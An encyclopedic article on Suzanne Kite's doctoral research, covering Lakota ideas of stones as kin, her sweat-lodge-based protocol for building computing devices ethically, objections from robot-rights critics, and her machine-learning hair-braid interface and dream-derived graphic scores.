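# Suzanne Kite's doctoral research on Lakota knowledge, dreams and computation

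## The dissertation and the Lakota ideas it starts from

Suzanne Kite, who works under the name Kite, is an artist, composer and scholar who grew up in Southern California. She is Oglála Lakota; the Oglála are one of the seven divisions of the Lakota, an Indigenous people of the northern Great Plains. In 2023 she completed a doctorate at Concordia University in Montreal with the dissertation "Hél čhaŋkú kiŋ ȟpáye (There lies the road)", subtitled "How to Make Art in a Good Way". "Good Way" is her English term for making or acting ethically, in right relation to everyone and everything the work affects. She asks what this requires of an artist. She extends the question to computers and AI because they are made of metals and minerals, which in Lakota teaching are more than raw material.

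Kite trained first in music. The biography in the American Composers Orchestra's *Kite* lists a BFA in composition from the art school CalArts, an MFA from Bard College in New York State and the PhD in fine arts from Concordia. While at Concordia, she was a research assistant at the Initiative for Indigenous Futures, a partnership that studies how Indigenous communities imagine their futures, often through digital media. The Initiative's *Suzanne Kite* describes her subject as contemporary Lakota mythologies and epistemologies, and mentions carbon fiber sculptures, video installations and a small experimental electronic music label that she helped run. By the time of Oklahoma Contemporary's 2023 interview, *Kite's Wóaič’ibleze (Self-Reflection) (2023)*, she had decided that she was really a collage artist.

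### The record and the texts around it

The public record of the dissertation is thin. Érudit's *Thèses et mémoires par auteur commençant par K*, a listing of Concordia theses on a Quebec platform for scholarly publishing, has Kite's name, the year and the full title, and sends readers to the university's repository for the text. It carries no abstract, chapter list, supervisor's name or conclusion. An account of her argument therefore has to rest on what she published and exhibited in the years around it. The main texts are these:

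- Lewis, Arista and colleagues' *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), an essay to which Kite contributed the Lakota part
- her chapter "How to Build Anything Ethically" in the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops Position Paper* (2020)
- the leaflet for a New York exhibition with the same main title as the dissertation, the Vera List Center's *Hél čhaŋkú kiŋ ȟpáye (There lies the road)* (2021)
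- an essay on the ethics of an artist's materials, Kite's *Postmodernism Is Not Permission* (2023)

Much of this probably went into the dissertation, but the record does not show which parts or in what form.

In May 2021 the Vera List Center, an arts research centre at The New School in New York, held a public conversation whose title, "A Dialogue About Making Art in a Good Way", is close to the dissertation's subtitle. Kite spoke with the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan, the Lakota scholar Clementine Bordeaux and Jason Edward Lewis, a digital media theorist with a research chair at Concordia. According to the Vera List Center's *Hél čhaŋkú kiŋ ȟpáye (There lies the road)*, the panel discussed how respect and reciprocity with the nonhuman can inform art. This description is probably the closest published statement of the dissertation's question.

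Kite's answer, summarized from the texts listed above, begins with the Lakota view that people have relations with other beings, including stones, animals and spirits. These relations bring obligations, and Lakota communities have long-established steps for meeting them. Anyone who makes a thing takes its materials, and sometimes the idea for it, from such beings. To make it in a Good Way, the maker has to meet those obligations at every stage, beginning well before any work in the studio.

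Kite's two best-known texts on AI came out three and five years before her dissertation. She was a Concordia student by 2019, when the Trudeau Foundation, a Canadian charity that supports doctoral research, made her one of its scholars; the foundation's *Suzanne Kite* lists her programme as fine arts. That same year, she and Althea Thauberger produced an installation for the first Toronto Biennial of Art, according to Open Ears' *KITE*. She was still a doctoral candidate in February 2022, when she gave the talk listed as *Kite, Spring 2022, Art, Technology, & Society Lecture Series* (2022) at St. Norbert College. The earliest work in the sequence is *Everything I Say Is True*, a performance whose script Kite later annotated with her sources.

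| Date | Text or work |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | *Everything I Say Is True*, performance in Banff (Kite) |
| 2018 | *Making Kin with the Machines*, essay (Lewis and colleagues); *Listener*, a work with wearable electronics |
| 2019 | A published conversation with her grandfather about stones and spirit; *Call to Arms*, installation (Open Ears) |
| 2020 | "How to Build Anything Ethically", chapter |
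| 2021 | An article on Lakota relationships with the stars; the May dialogue; the December exhibition (Vera List Center) |
| 2023 | The dissertation; *Postmodernism Is Not Permission*, essay, October (Kite) |

### Artworks as research

Kite's biographies describe her method as research-creation, the term Canadian universities use for academic research in which making artworks is part of both the method and the result. *Radicle Assemblages* (Andres, 2019) is an example of what Concordia accepts as research-creation. Kelly Andres earned a doctorate there with a studio-based project and developed the artworks as part of the study.

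What such a work contributes to knowledge is disputed. Gadie (2022) wrote his thesis, *The Art School PhD*, on British art doctorates because it was unclear how artists contribute to knowledge. He starts from the Coldstream Report of 1960, which set art schools on the path to joining universities and, in his account, opened a gap between art practice and its history and theory. Kite does not seem much troubled by that gap. In her *artist statement* (August 2020), she says she believes that "Lakota epistemology is done through artwork", above all through performance and things that people wear. Some of her questions could also be answered only by building something, such as "What does a Lakota data-visualizing interface look like?", which Kamloops Art Gallery quotes.

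For example, Kite based the structure of her 2017 performance on a sweat lodge ceremony she attended in California in 2016, where her grandfather was teaching other people how to hold the ceremony. A sweat lodge is a small domed structure in which participants pray and sing while water on heated stones fills the air with steam. The ceremony began with a teaching, followed by evidence, a display of the truth, and finally an accusation against those who do not believe. Kite kept this order but, in her own description, emptied it of Lakota content. She then filled it with family papers, FBI documents and some physics.

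In the section called "Evidence", she asks what would make her, or anything she makes, Oglála, and considers a membership card, enrollment documents, a flute, beads and belief. She also asks in the script, "How can I think in Lakota if I cannot speak Lakota?" The physics is about light cones, the regions of space and time that a flash of light from a single event can reach. For a related sculpture, Kite calculated which stars a flash of light from the moment of her birth could have reached so far. Her point in the script is that if past and present are as close together as she takes them to be in Lakota, a person's past actions are never quite over, and that person remains responsible for them.

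Kite learned an order of steps by sitting through a ceremony. Her performance showed that an artist can use that order in a gallery to present a claim to strangers without using the ceremony's sacred content. She could have described the structure in an article, but then she would not have found out whether it worked in front of an audience. A performance like this cannot establish that time is not linear.

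### Beings, relatives and obligations

An ontology is an account of what exists and what counts as a being, and an epistemology is an account of what knowledge is and how people gain it. The two are hard to separate in Kite's work, since whether a person can learn from a stone depends on what a stone is. Kite begins her part of the essay with Lewis and colleagues with ontology, because she holds that people can only form relations with something once they recognise it as a being. She uses the anthropologist Philippe Descola's term "interiority" for what such beings have in common. Descola's term roughly means mind, soul or consciousness, including the ability to dream. She also takes a list of beings with interiority in the Lakota world from another anthropologist, David Posthumus, which includes animals, ghosts, rocks, trees, weather, medicine bundles and weapons.

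"Nonhuman" is Kite's general word for all of these. In her 2023 essay she extends it to beings outside "our knowability as humans", so her ontology leaves room for beings people may never know much about. She understands the Lakota word wakȟáŋ as sacred or holy, and in the title of her part of the 2018 essay she glosses it as "that which cannot be understood". She also cites George Sword, an Oglála holy man whose words the ethnographer James R. Walker published in 1917. Sword called wakȟáŋ the basis of kinship among humans and between humans and nonhumans. In Kite's argument, being unable to fully know what a stone is also seems to give a maker some reason not to treat it as nothing.

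Two further words, niyá (breath) and šiču (spirit), concern what makes a being an individual. Breath and spirit both come from outside the being, from a powerful entity called Tákuškaŋškaŋ, whom Kite distinguishes from the Christian God. She writes that people can see spirits, draw them out and even bribe them, but cannot create them. In Hexagram's *Performance Suzanne Kite*, an episode of a podcast on research-creation, she returns to these concepts when reflecting on her relationships to artificial beings.

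Beings of all these kinds can be relatives. Kite's main example of how people become relatives is the huŋká, a ceremony that makes two people kin. In Walker's description, which she quotes, the person who wants the ceremony should first ask whether he can provide the feasts, then give away everything he owns for the occasion and ask his family and friends to give as well. The ceremony makes only human relatives, but Kite takes its reciprocity as a framework for relations with all beings. She finds support in the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., for whom respect includes seeking "communications and covenants" with other forms of life. Kinship can still involve killing. According to Kim TallBear, a Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate scholar whom Kite quotes, the difference between Western and Indigenous ontologies is that Indigenous people know that they are eating their relatives and that nobody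 gets to live without killing.

A protocol is a set of agreed steps and obligations by which people properly enter a relation and keep it. The Lakota author Severt Young Bear writes of the huŋká, "There is a right and wrong way." In her chapter of the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops Position Paper*, Kite defines the Good Way as the Lakota way of talking about ethical protocols. Her cousin Corey Stover adds that the Lakota look seven generations ahead to make sure that the earth will still provide. Protocols can change. Kite writes that Lakota knowledge is not static, because decisions have effects and people must keep making them again. She offers no general rule for who may say that a protocol has changed, but her examples point to elders, relatives and the community.

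The last concept is íŋyaŋ, stone, which is also the name of a being. In the leaflet for the Vera List Center, Kite reports that John Duane Goes In Center connects Fairburn agates, which are banded stones, with the rise of the Black Hills. She links the agates to a creation account in which Íŋyaŋ was lonely and bled dry to create the world. Stone comes before everything else in this account, so it makes sense that Kite's grandfather, Standing Cloud (Maȟpíya Nážiŋ in Lakota, Bill Stover in English), calls the stones in his hand ancestors. He describes them as seeing what happens in the world and wanting to help people. He told her that each of his stones either has taught him something or "is in the process of teaching me something".

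Kite takes the teachings primarily from her family: Standing Cloud, her great-aunt Mary, Corey Stover and her aunt Melita Stover Janis. Much of the vocabulary comes from anthropologists. Her subject is Lakota thought now, but the article from which she takes Posthumus's list is about Lakota belief in the nineteenth century. The evidence that the ideas are still held today is mostly her family's testimony. Kite does not claim to show what Lakota people in general believe, which would need more evidence than this, and she states in her 2020 chapter that she does not speak for all Lakota. There is also some reason to think that the central idea is not peculiar to one family. Bordeaux, who spoke at the 2021 dialogue, traces kinship with other-than-human beings through Lakota storytelling, poetry and material culture in the doctoral dissertation *Wówayupike*.

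### Knowledge from the body and from a place

Kite starts from "embodied knowledge-making", which she told Oklahoma Contemporary is a core part of how Lakota people create. She said she sees it in the way her relatives bead, dance and make new songs. Someone who learns a song this way learns it from a particular relative, by singing it herself. Computing, by contrast, mostly treats knowledge as information that can leave its source without loss. A file is the same in Montreal as in Kyle, a town on the Pine Ridge Reservation in South Dakota, no matter who opens it.

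Her most detailed example is George Sword's ceremonial clothing. In *Postmodernism Is Not Permission*, she describes the outfit as made of materials from animals, and therefore of relationships with them. Any designs on it may have come to the maker in dreams or visions. Sword wears it in ceremony to communicate with spirits. A museum could record the pattern and measurements, but on Kite's account the outfit fulfills its purpose only when somebody with the right relations wears it.

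Listening is the part of the theory that draws on Kite's work as a composer. In her 2020 statement, she writes that people can listen through materials and systems that contain no audio, such as a text or a sculpture. In her notes for the 2021 exhibition, she extends this to nonhumans. The listener must first accept that they are beings, then attend to how they make their own knowledge, so that human makers can reflect it in new work. Sceptics will object that a person listening to a stone may be hearing only her own thoughts. Kite offers no test to tell the two apart. A remark in the 2017 script suggests that her grandfather advised her to stop thinking, and she answers there that she cannot because she is "too indoctrinated".

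Lewis and colleagues call place the prime context of knowledge, and they do not accept that abstraction is a higher form of thought. For them, knowledge is what allows a person to walk a good path through a territory, and communities share it through language, ceremony and story. Kite connects this idea to ethics through the environmental philosopher Jim Cheney, who argued that stories about a place bind the self to its geography and so give a person a moral position among others. She concludes that ethics comes from context, and that people build protocols from that ethics. On this view, a set of universal principles, the usual form of an AI ethics code, would lack the context that gives it force.

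As an Oglála artist from California, Kite ran early into the difficulty of defining herself by place. In *Everything I Say Is True*, she asks, "If I am Oglala because of location, where am I?" and tries Kyle, Portland and her parents' house as answers. Digital work makes the problem worse. Lewis and colleagues ask how Indigenous people can reconcile the bodily experience of being on the land with the mostly disembodied experience of virtual spaces, and they admit that they do not know whether frameworks tied to particular peoples can become general guidelines for AI. By 2018, Kite was already approaching the problem by denying that AI is placeless, since the machines that run it contain materials taken from the ground in places where people live.

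## From stones to computers: the argument and the steps for building a device

Kite took a side in an argument about whom AI ethics should protect when she denied that AI is placeless. Lewis and colleagues wrote the 2018 essay in answer to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, who had approved of design guidelines that put human well-being at the centre of AI. Lewis and colleagues proposed a wider circle of relatives that could include machines. In the Hawaiian section, Noelani Arista suggests treating AI like the land that feeds people. In the Cree section, Archer Pechawis reports that most of the guests at a dinner he gave for Native friends opposed accepting AI as kin. Kite's Lakota section starts with the stones that the machines come from.

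### The argument about stones

Kite does not set out her argument formally, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Stones, metals and minerals can have a will of their own and can be kin to people.
2. Computers consist largely of metals and minerals that somebody took from the ground in a particular place.
3. Melting, refining and soldering these materials does not stop them from being what they were.
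4. People owe their kin respect, and something in return for what they take.

It follows that anyone who makes a computer is already in relationships that carry duties. Makers have these duties even if they neglect them or never ask where the metal came from.

The claim that stones have a will is plainest in the leaflet for the 2021 exhibition, where the Vera List Center describes metals, rocks and minerals as "capable of both volition and kinship with human beings". In a statement in the ISEA Archives, the records of an international symposium on electronic art, Kite and her collaborator Devin Ronneberg write slightly more cautiously that such materials "can be" capable of volition.

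The family teachings behind this argument are mostly about particular stones. Kite's aunt Melita Stover Janis says that a special stone takes years to find and that "It's looking for you its whole life too." Copper ore does not reach a factory this way, so Kite needs a more general teaching about stone to connect a healing stone to the metal in a computer. The creation account in which Íŋyaŋ's blood made the world could supply it. Kite was still asking where knowledge about stones comes from in November 2021, when she helped lead a songwriting workshop on the question at Common Field's convening, a meeting of arts organisations.

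The materials in computers come out of the ground. Rachel M. Tang, in *Kite: When Dreams Become Datasets* (2025), quotes a talk in which Kite asked what computers are "but stones or rare minerals mined from the earth". The Albuquerque Journal's exhibition report, *Suzanne Kite's 'Dreaming with AI' at MoCNA invites play and reflection*, adds the example of crystal oscillators, the pieces of quartz that keep a computer's time. Kite and Ronneberg made the same point in 2019 with a sculpture, *Ínyan Iyé (Telling Rock)*. The materials they list for it include gold, silver, copper and silicon, as well as "song" and "machine learning decisions".

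Of her premises, Kite least defends the one that metals stay connected to the stones they came from after melting and refining. In 2018 she wrote that thinking of AI apart from its materials cuts its connection to the stones, which assumes that the connection survives smelting. In *Androids Made of Mourning Metals* (2022), an android tells the reader, "Each of my metals holds a ghost", an idea Kite credits to a phone call with her cousin Corey Stover. But the text is experimental fiction, and she generated most of its language with GPT-2, an early language model, so it gives the argument little support. The sweat lodge may offer better support. Stones in the lodge heat up, make steam and eventually crumble, and Kite calls such transformation the most important part of the ceremony. If a stone remains a grandfather through all this, then a change of form does not by itself end the relationship.

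The duties come from the reciprocity of the huŋká ceremony. Kite also gives a more political reason for extending them to objects. She argues that a willingness to enslave even a single object reflects a way of thinking that endangers every being. This is doubtful as history, because countries abolished slavery without changing how they regarded stones. A weaker claim is more plausible, that when people divide the world into relatives and resources, whoever draws the line can leave some people out of the relatives. Lewis and colleagues recall that scientists and preachers once classed Indigenous people as nonhuman.

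### Materials, machines and programs

Kite asserts that the materials in a computer are beings. This is different from claiming that the assembled computer is a being, or that an AI program running on it is one. Of these three claims, her argument about duties requires only the first, so showing that a chatbot has no inner life would not refute it. She wrote in 2018 that she was not arguing about which entities "display enough intelligence to deserve relationships".

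She is much less definite about the assembled computer. In the same essay she asks, "Do the machines contain spirits already, given by an outside force?" and does not answer. Things people make can be beings in her account, since she counts medicine bundles and weapons among them. But she also holds that people cannot create spirits, so building a computer is not enough to give it one. In her 2020 chapter she asks builders to name the device and care for it "in life and in death", but says she is not asking readers to think of the computer as sacred. She seems to be proposing that people treat the computer as they would a being, though she does not claim to know that it is one.

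Kite leaves open whether an AI program is a being, but she rules out two familiar stories about how it could become one, in which a machine wakes up by itself or a human inventor gives it life, as a god would. Neither fits a cosmology in which breath and spirit come from Tákuškaŋškaŋ, so if a program did have a spirit, neither the program nor the programmer would be its source. By 2025, according to Tang, Kite was saying that AI is not a collaborator in her art but a vessel, an instrument or another kind of conduit. That remark came after the dissertation, but it fits the earlier texts fairly well because a vessel need not be a being.

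### Building a device by the steps of a sweat lodge

In her 2020 chapter, "How to Build Anything Ethically", Kite tries to turn these duties into instructions. The chapter came out of two workshops that the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group held in Hawaiʻi. Kite wrote the central part with Corey Stover and Melita Stover Janis, and Scott Benesiinaabandan contributed notes. The chapter lists the steps for building a Lakota sweat lodge in one column and those for building a computing device in a Good Way in the other.

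They chose the sweat lodge because it is a tool for producing knowledge and because many separate protocols have to work together in it. Kite writes that a builder who has completed every step can be sure of having built the lodge in a Good Way. The device is one of eight "protocol streams" she proposes for a complete AI; others cover data, software and governance. She begins with hardware because she thinks AI cannot be ethical until its physical components are.

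A circuit board is a good test. It is the flat sheet that holds a computer's chips, usually made of glass fibre and resin with copper tracks.

**Learning and consultation.** Before building their own lodge, a person serves as Fire Keeper for somebody else and learns slowly from elders and community members. They begin an independent practice only after a vision in which the spirits call for it. The device's builders would also have to study, and to consult a committee of knowledge keepers with expertise in computation, ethics and mining. For the circuit board, this means the designer talks to somebody who understands copper mines before choosing the copper. Designers today more commonly choose a board by price and performance.

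**Need.** A community builds a lodge because people need purification, prayer or medicine. Kite says the device will house an AI program, but she does not ask at this stage whether anybody needs the program. This omission matters because the easiest way to avoid harming a place with a mine is not to build the device. Stover comes closer to setting a limit when he says that people should sometimes look elsewhere for willows "instead of decimating an entire family" of them.

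**Stakeholders.** Those with a stake in a lodge include human, plant and animal peoples, stone spirits and guardian spirits. For the device, Kite lists eight groups:

- the communities where the raw materials originate
- the raw materials themselves
- the environment around them
- the communities that transport affects
- the communities with the knowledge to build the device
- the communities that build it
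- the communities that use it or feel its effects
- its creators

She contrasts these with the directors, shareholders, employees and consumers whom a technology company counts as stakeholders. Most circuit boards already fail on this point because smelters commonly mix ore from different mines. The company that buys the finished board often cannot name the places its copper came from, let alone consult anyone who lives there.

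**Materials.** The lodge takes sixteen willows, and the builder offers tobacco for them, or a piece of hair if there is no tobacco. Lakota exchange can go as far as offering one's own flesh or everything one owns. Kite explains that this generosity is modeled on the animals, which give themselves to people under long-standing agreements. For the device, she asks what builders offer to the Earth and to the people whose land they dig up. She begins with fair wages for human kin and repair of the land for nonhuman kin.

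Beyond payment, she argues that builders should work towards devices that use no new material, and eventually none from mines. This follows from Stover's rule against taking anything "that can't be replaced in a reasonable amount of time". Copper ore, unlike willows, does not grow back, so mining it breaks this rule even if the workers are paid well. A board made with recycled copper would come closer to meeting it. The resin is harder to recycle because it does not melt once it has set.

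Kite's own evidence about supply chains is brief and stops at 2019. She cites Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's 2018 study of the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, in which they found exploited labour at every level of the system. She also cites a magazine article from the same year whose author argued that recycling will not solve the problem of electronic waste. These sources make it plausible that an ordinary board fails, but Kite does not trace one back to a mine.

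**Assembly.** The lodge builders pray each time they cross two willow poles and tie them with coloured cloth. The poles form an eight-pointed star at the top, and Stover Janis says the spirits come in through it. Benesiinaabandan adds that the arrangement has four levels above the ground and four reflected below it, making a sphere. The poles both support the lodge and carry meaning, and Kite thinks circuitry could do the same. The copper tracks on the board would have to carry current, but their layout could also be a design that invites spirits in. The builders would offer tobacco at each step. The processor and memory need particular care, like the fire that heats the stones, because they are where the builder perceives the AI's "location" (Kite's quotation marks).

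**Use.** Singers in the lodge offer tobacco to the stones and ask their spirits to wake up and help. Kite compares this to a programmer calling code to run, though the parallel is loose because the singers are making a request, not giving a command. Songs correspond to algorithms, and water turning to steam corresponds to electric current becoming information that people can understand. On the circuit board, this is when somebody switches on the power. Finally, the makers announce the device to its stakeholders and name it, as Lakota people hold a feast with dried meat and chokecherry juice for a new object that has a spirit. Kite wants everyone affected to know what the builders have made and why. Electronics companies announce products to customers, which leaves out most of her eight groups.

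**Repair, reuse and end of life.** When the season is over, people take the covers off the lodge and leave the frame if they will need it again. Otherwise they can burn the materials or return them to the earth. Kite asks builders to design the device for the right to repair, so that owners can fix it or have someone else fix it, and to make its parts recyclable and reusable. Builders also remain responsible for the device's "afterlife". A circuit board meets these standards if its owner can get the wiring diagram and spare parts, and if its maker takes it back when nobody can fix it any more. Many boards don't, because manufacturers keep the diagrams to themselves. Manufacturers' responsibility also tends to end with the warranty, except where the law makes them pay for collection.

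Kite describes no device that has passed every stage. She admits in the chapter that some of her proposals are not yet possible, and that others would require technology companies to reverse who gets paid most for the use of resources. The University of Waterloo's abstract for a talk in November 2023, the year of the dissertation, repeats this warning almost word for word (*How to Build Anything Ethically*, 2023). The procedure is therefore a standard that existing computers fail, and not yet a tested method for making better ones. Its steps also deserve less trust than the lodge protocols they are compared with, because generations of people have used and corrected those protocols, whereas Kite and her relatives had only just worked out the ones for the computer.

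### Readers who do not think that stones are alive

Kite is inconsistent about how much an outsider has to accept. In the abstract for her talk at the Eyeo Festival's *Nonhuman Futures* (2022), she says the first step towards a relation with anything nonhuman is to know that it is a being. In her 2020 chapter, she asks readers only to consider at what point they would give respect to materials or objects. Someone who thinks that stones are inert cannot decide otherwise just because the belief would improve mining. For this reader, the argument fails at its first premise, and the duties need some other support.

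Many of the steps can be justified without assuming that stones are alive. People who live near a mine drink the water and breathe the dust, which is enough reason to consult them, pay them fairly and clean up afterwards. Builders also have reason to publish where their materials come from and to make devices last, since longer-lasting devices mean less digging and less waste. The concern for seven generations also holds without that assumption, because it is about people who will need the land. *AI and relationships*, a blog post at the University of British Columbia, shows how an outsider can take up the procedure. It describes the duties to workers, communities and the environment with approval, without settling whether stones are alive.

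A duty based on harm gives no reason for the prayers, the tobacco or the feast, although announcing the device still makes sense as public notice. It also changes how much the builder must give back. In the notes for her 2021 exhibition, Kite writes of "seeking always to give more gifts than we receive", while a duty based on harm ends once the builder has made up for the damage.

Somebody who cares only about harm might not object to a mine on the Moon, where there are no people, animals or rivers. On Kite's account, the miners would still owe the stone something. Mines on Earth nearly always affect somebody, so in practice the belief that stones are kin more often changes the reasons for a duty than the duty itself.

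The exception is Kite's aim of giving up mined materials altogether. This aim is hard to justify by harm alone, because a well-run mine might do the people around it more good than harm. Kite does not say what builders would owe a town that depends on mining if they stopped buying its copper.

### The objection from human welfare

No published critic appears to have answered Kite's stone argument directly. The nearest serious objection is to robot rights. In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argue that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. For them, being human means living in a body among other people, and machines are things through which people do this, so a robot cannot be a victim. They think that debating robot rights draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as those who face biased algorithms or do badly paid work labelling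 data.

Their clearest example is Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who in October 2019 described how a delivery robot blocked a curb ramp and trapped her on the road. They write that asking whether a ban would infringe the robot's rights is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". Birhane and van Dijk made the same case to a general audience in *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) later made the objection more political in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*. They compare robot rights to corporate rights and warn that robot rights could shield companies from legal accountability.

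Kite has a good reply to much of this. She does not ask for legal rights for machines, and she holds a device's creators, never the device, responsible for what it does. Six of her eight stakeholder groups are people. Birhane and van Dijk say it is hard to draw a boundary around an AI system because so much hidden human labour goes into it, and Kite draws it wider still, to include the mine and the people who live beside it. Birhane and van Dijk even allow that people should take care of artifacts because this respects those who made them, which would justify much of Kite's advice on repair. It is also not clear that concern for machines reduces concern for people, since Birhane and van Dijk support this claim with examples but do not measure the effect.

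The objection does have force against the language of slavery in the 2018 essay. Birhane and van Dijk argue that nobody can dehumanize a thing that was never human, and that listing robots with enslaved people dehumanizes those people. They also reject any view that treats objects and humans as equals, whereas Kite writes that the status of nonhumans "is not inferior to that of humans". This difference could matter if a builder with limited money had to choose between raising miners' wages and restoring a hillside where nobody lives. Birhane and van Dijk would presumably choose the wages. Kite counts both as debts to kin and gives no rule for which should come first.

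## How movement and dreams become designs and sound

Kite's steps for building a device begin after someone has a device in mind, so they leave out where the idea for a new work comes from. That was the subject of her exhibition "Hél čhaŋkú kiŋ ȟpáye (There lies the road)" at PS122 Gallery in New York from 3 to 12 December 2021. The exhibition concluded a year of research on how artists can use AI under Lakota protocols. In one room, Kite ran three hundred feet of braided synthetic hair across the floor, and software turned visitors' movements into projected images of flowing rock. In the other, she showed two videos of conversations, a piece of music composed in stones, and diagrams of her method that she made with the designer Bobby Joe Smith III.

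### The diagrams

Kite worked out the diagrams in conversation with Lakota community members. In the Vera List Center leaflet, she presents each as a view of how people make something, "whether an artwork or an AI".

The new work floats in the middle of the dome, between earth and stars and between what people can and cannot know. Seven lines surround it. They come from the sweat lodge, where people honour the four directions, the heavens, the earth and themselves. Kite does not attach a separate debt to the dome, but a maker presumably has to acknowledge everything the lines stand for.

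The kapemni is a twisting vortex, drawn as two joined cones, that links the world above with the world below. Kite uses it to represent the moment when an idea arrives from the Other World, "the lightning strike of transformation". She is clearest here about the maker's obligations, which are to give thanks for the idea, hold a feast for the tools and give back more than was received. The two cones also represent how land and sky mirror each other. In the brochure for a later exhibition, MIT List Visual Arts Center's *List Projects 31* (2025), the curators give the example of the Pleiades, which correspond to Black Elk Peak in South Dakota.

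The circling diagram consists of spheres with points at which the maker listens, exchanges something, or gives a gift or a feast. This suggests that the debt is owed at many stages of the work, not only at the end. Kite made a similar point in conversation with the Métis writer Riel Bellow. In their *Practising the Unattainable* (2021), she says that she constantly has to go back to the people she learned from and consult them.

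Kite labels the last diagram Oáli, "ladder", but does not explain it in her notes. It may stand for passing between levels, as the kapemni does, but that is a guess.

Kite's interviews with the Lakota musician Santee Witt, part of her dissertation fieldwork, come closer than the diagrams to showing how an idea reaches a person. She asked him where new songs come from. Witt began one song by singing with the birds in a tree outside his house, and he recalled that they joined in. In a passage of the dissertation that the MIT List Visual Arts Center quotes, Kite concludes that "He is the channel, prayer is the protocol", and that he receives a song in return. On this account, a composer prepares properly and then listens, and the song is not entirely the composer's invention.

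### How the hair-braid interface works

Kite's main tool for listening with the body is the hair-braid interface, a long synthetic braid with sensors. Its movement controls sound or image through machine learning. She built it with James Hurwitz and later expanded it with Devin Ronneberg. She uses hair because Lakota ways of knowing treat it as an extra-sensory tool that works physically, metaphorically and spiritually at once, according to Ars Electronica (2018), the festival in Linz where she performed *Listener*.

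The input is movement. C Magazine describes an accelerometer woven into the hair. In their notes to an article on *Listener*, Kite and Baudemann also mention angles of rotation and say the software is Wekinator. Rebecca Fiebrink developed this free program as a doctoral student at Princeton so that musicians could build instruments without writing code for every gesture.

The program produces a mapping, a rule that turns sensor readings into settings for a sound. As Fiebrink explains in *Interactive Machine Learning for Music*, a musician demonstrates a movement and pairs it with the sound she wants. After a few such pairs, a learning algorithm fits a function to them. This is regression, because the output is a number rather than a category.

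Suppose a performer wants the angle of the braid to control the pitch of a note (all the numbers here are invented). She lets the braid hang straight down, at 0 degrees, and pairs this with 200 hertz, or vibrations per second. Then she lifts it until it is level, at 90 degrees, and pairs this with 380 hertz. The simplest function that fits both examples is a straight line:

pitch = 200 + 2 × angle

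When she holds the braid at 45 degrees, the software plays 290 hertz, a note she never demonstrated. If she raises it to 135 degrees, beyond both examples, the software plays 470 hertz.

If she decides that 290 hertz is wrong for the halfway position, she records a third example, 45 degrees with 340 hertz, and trains the software again. No straight line passes through all three points, but a small neural network can fit a curve close to them. At 60 degrees she would then probably hear something between 340 and 380 hertz.

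A real instrument has more sensor readings and more settings, so Wekinator can train several models side by side, one for each setting. Fiebrink reports that fewer than ten examples are sometimes enough and that training often takes seconds. Musicians judge the result by playing it, since a percentage score doesn't measure whether an instrument is comfortable or musical. When a player moves in a way unlike any of the examples, the software may produce a sound nobody planned. If the player likes it, she can add it to the examples.

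In the performance that accompanied the 2021 exhibition, the braid hung from the ceiling, and Kite bent it against her body to change recordings of musicians' improvisations as they played. Tang writes in her article on Kite that the software is ["actively listening and learning"](#) during such a performance.

The learning happens when somebody records examples and trains the software, and a performer normally plays a finished mapping. Tang may be describing retraining on stage, which Wekinator is fast enough to allow.

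Kite also uses the braid to change her own state. *Listener* follows a woman who wanders alone in the future and receives transmissions from "the Far Place", according to Independent Curators International's *Livestream Performance of Kite's Listener* (2020). As Kite recites and moves the braid, a computer records her voice, shuffles the recording every ten seconds and plays it back to her, so that she cannot hear herself speak normally. She told Bellow that this lets her listen in a way that ordinary life does not allow. A 2019 performance, *Pȟehíŋ kiŋ líla akhíšoke (Her hair was heavy)*, is bleaker. The braid controls the playback of text from GPT-2, and the piece ends with a parody of the Lord's Prayer addressed to uranium. Kite meant it to depict people who have turned away from healthy relationships with stones.

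### Why dreams count

Kite treats dreams as a source of knowledge, even though a dreamer can't show a dream to other people the way a performer can repeat a movement for them. To support this, she quotes the Blackfoot scholar Leroy Little Bear, who argues that dreams are "a basis of data intake because they are a real experience". He compares people who learn only while awake to a radio that stays on one station. Benesiinaabandan also told her that dreaming is the most important technology people have, because it weaves one day and one idea into the next.

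Kite's own account is the strongest of these. In a 2026 essay, *Handdreamers' Role in the Reforming of the Pupil*, she writes that dreams in Lakota worldviews are dialogues with nonhumans. If stones and spirits know things, and dreams are one way they tell people, then ignoring dreams means ignoring evidence. This follows only for someone who accepts that nonhumans communicate. Little Bear's point that a dream is a real experience is easier to accept, but it shows only that the dreamer had the dream, not that anything outside her caused it.

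Making things from dreams also has a Lakota precedent. Kite describes how women, and others who do women's styles of work, turned dreams into geometric designs in quillwork and on parfleche (painted rawhide). The maker did not necessarily decide what a design meant. She gave the object to someone who used it in ceremony, and it was up to that person to contemplate its meaning.

### From a dream to a performance

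Kite now calls her version of this practice "Dream to Design". The first step is to turn a dream into shapes, for which she uses a "shape kit" by the Lakota designer Sadie Red Wing, whose master's thesis was *Learning the Traditional Lakota Visual Language through Shape Play* (2016). The kit contains geometric signs for things such as a feather, a house, lightning and a cloud, and designers build larger patterns by repeating, combining and reflecting them. As a hypothetical example, someone who dreamed of a storm over a house might put lightning above the house and then mirror the pair. The dreamer makes these choices and doesn't need software.

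Kite then gives the design a physical form. She lays some designs out in stones and embroiders others with a Tajima, a computer-controlled machine that can stitch with conductive thread. NOME's gallery page *Mnišma wakignúŋke 1* describes one such embroidered work from 2023, a deer hide with thread and glass beads. Sophie Landres calls the hides "tactile music scores" and notes that no current runs through their thread. In 2021, Kite told Bellow that she wanted a musician to read an embroidered pattern by touch and then play it.

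Both the hides and the stones can therefore serve as graphic scores, which are music written as shapes or images that performers interpret. For *Wógligleya* (2021), which the Chicago ensemble Third Coast Percussion commissioned, Kite asked each of the four players to draw one of their own dreams with the shape kit. She hired one designer to combine the drawings into a single score and another to animate it for projection. The players decided beforehand what each symbol meant to them. In performance they began with noise, played through the symbols to the centre of the design and held a chord while Witt performed his own piece. Then they played through the score again and returned to noise.

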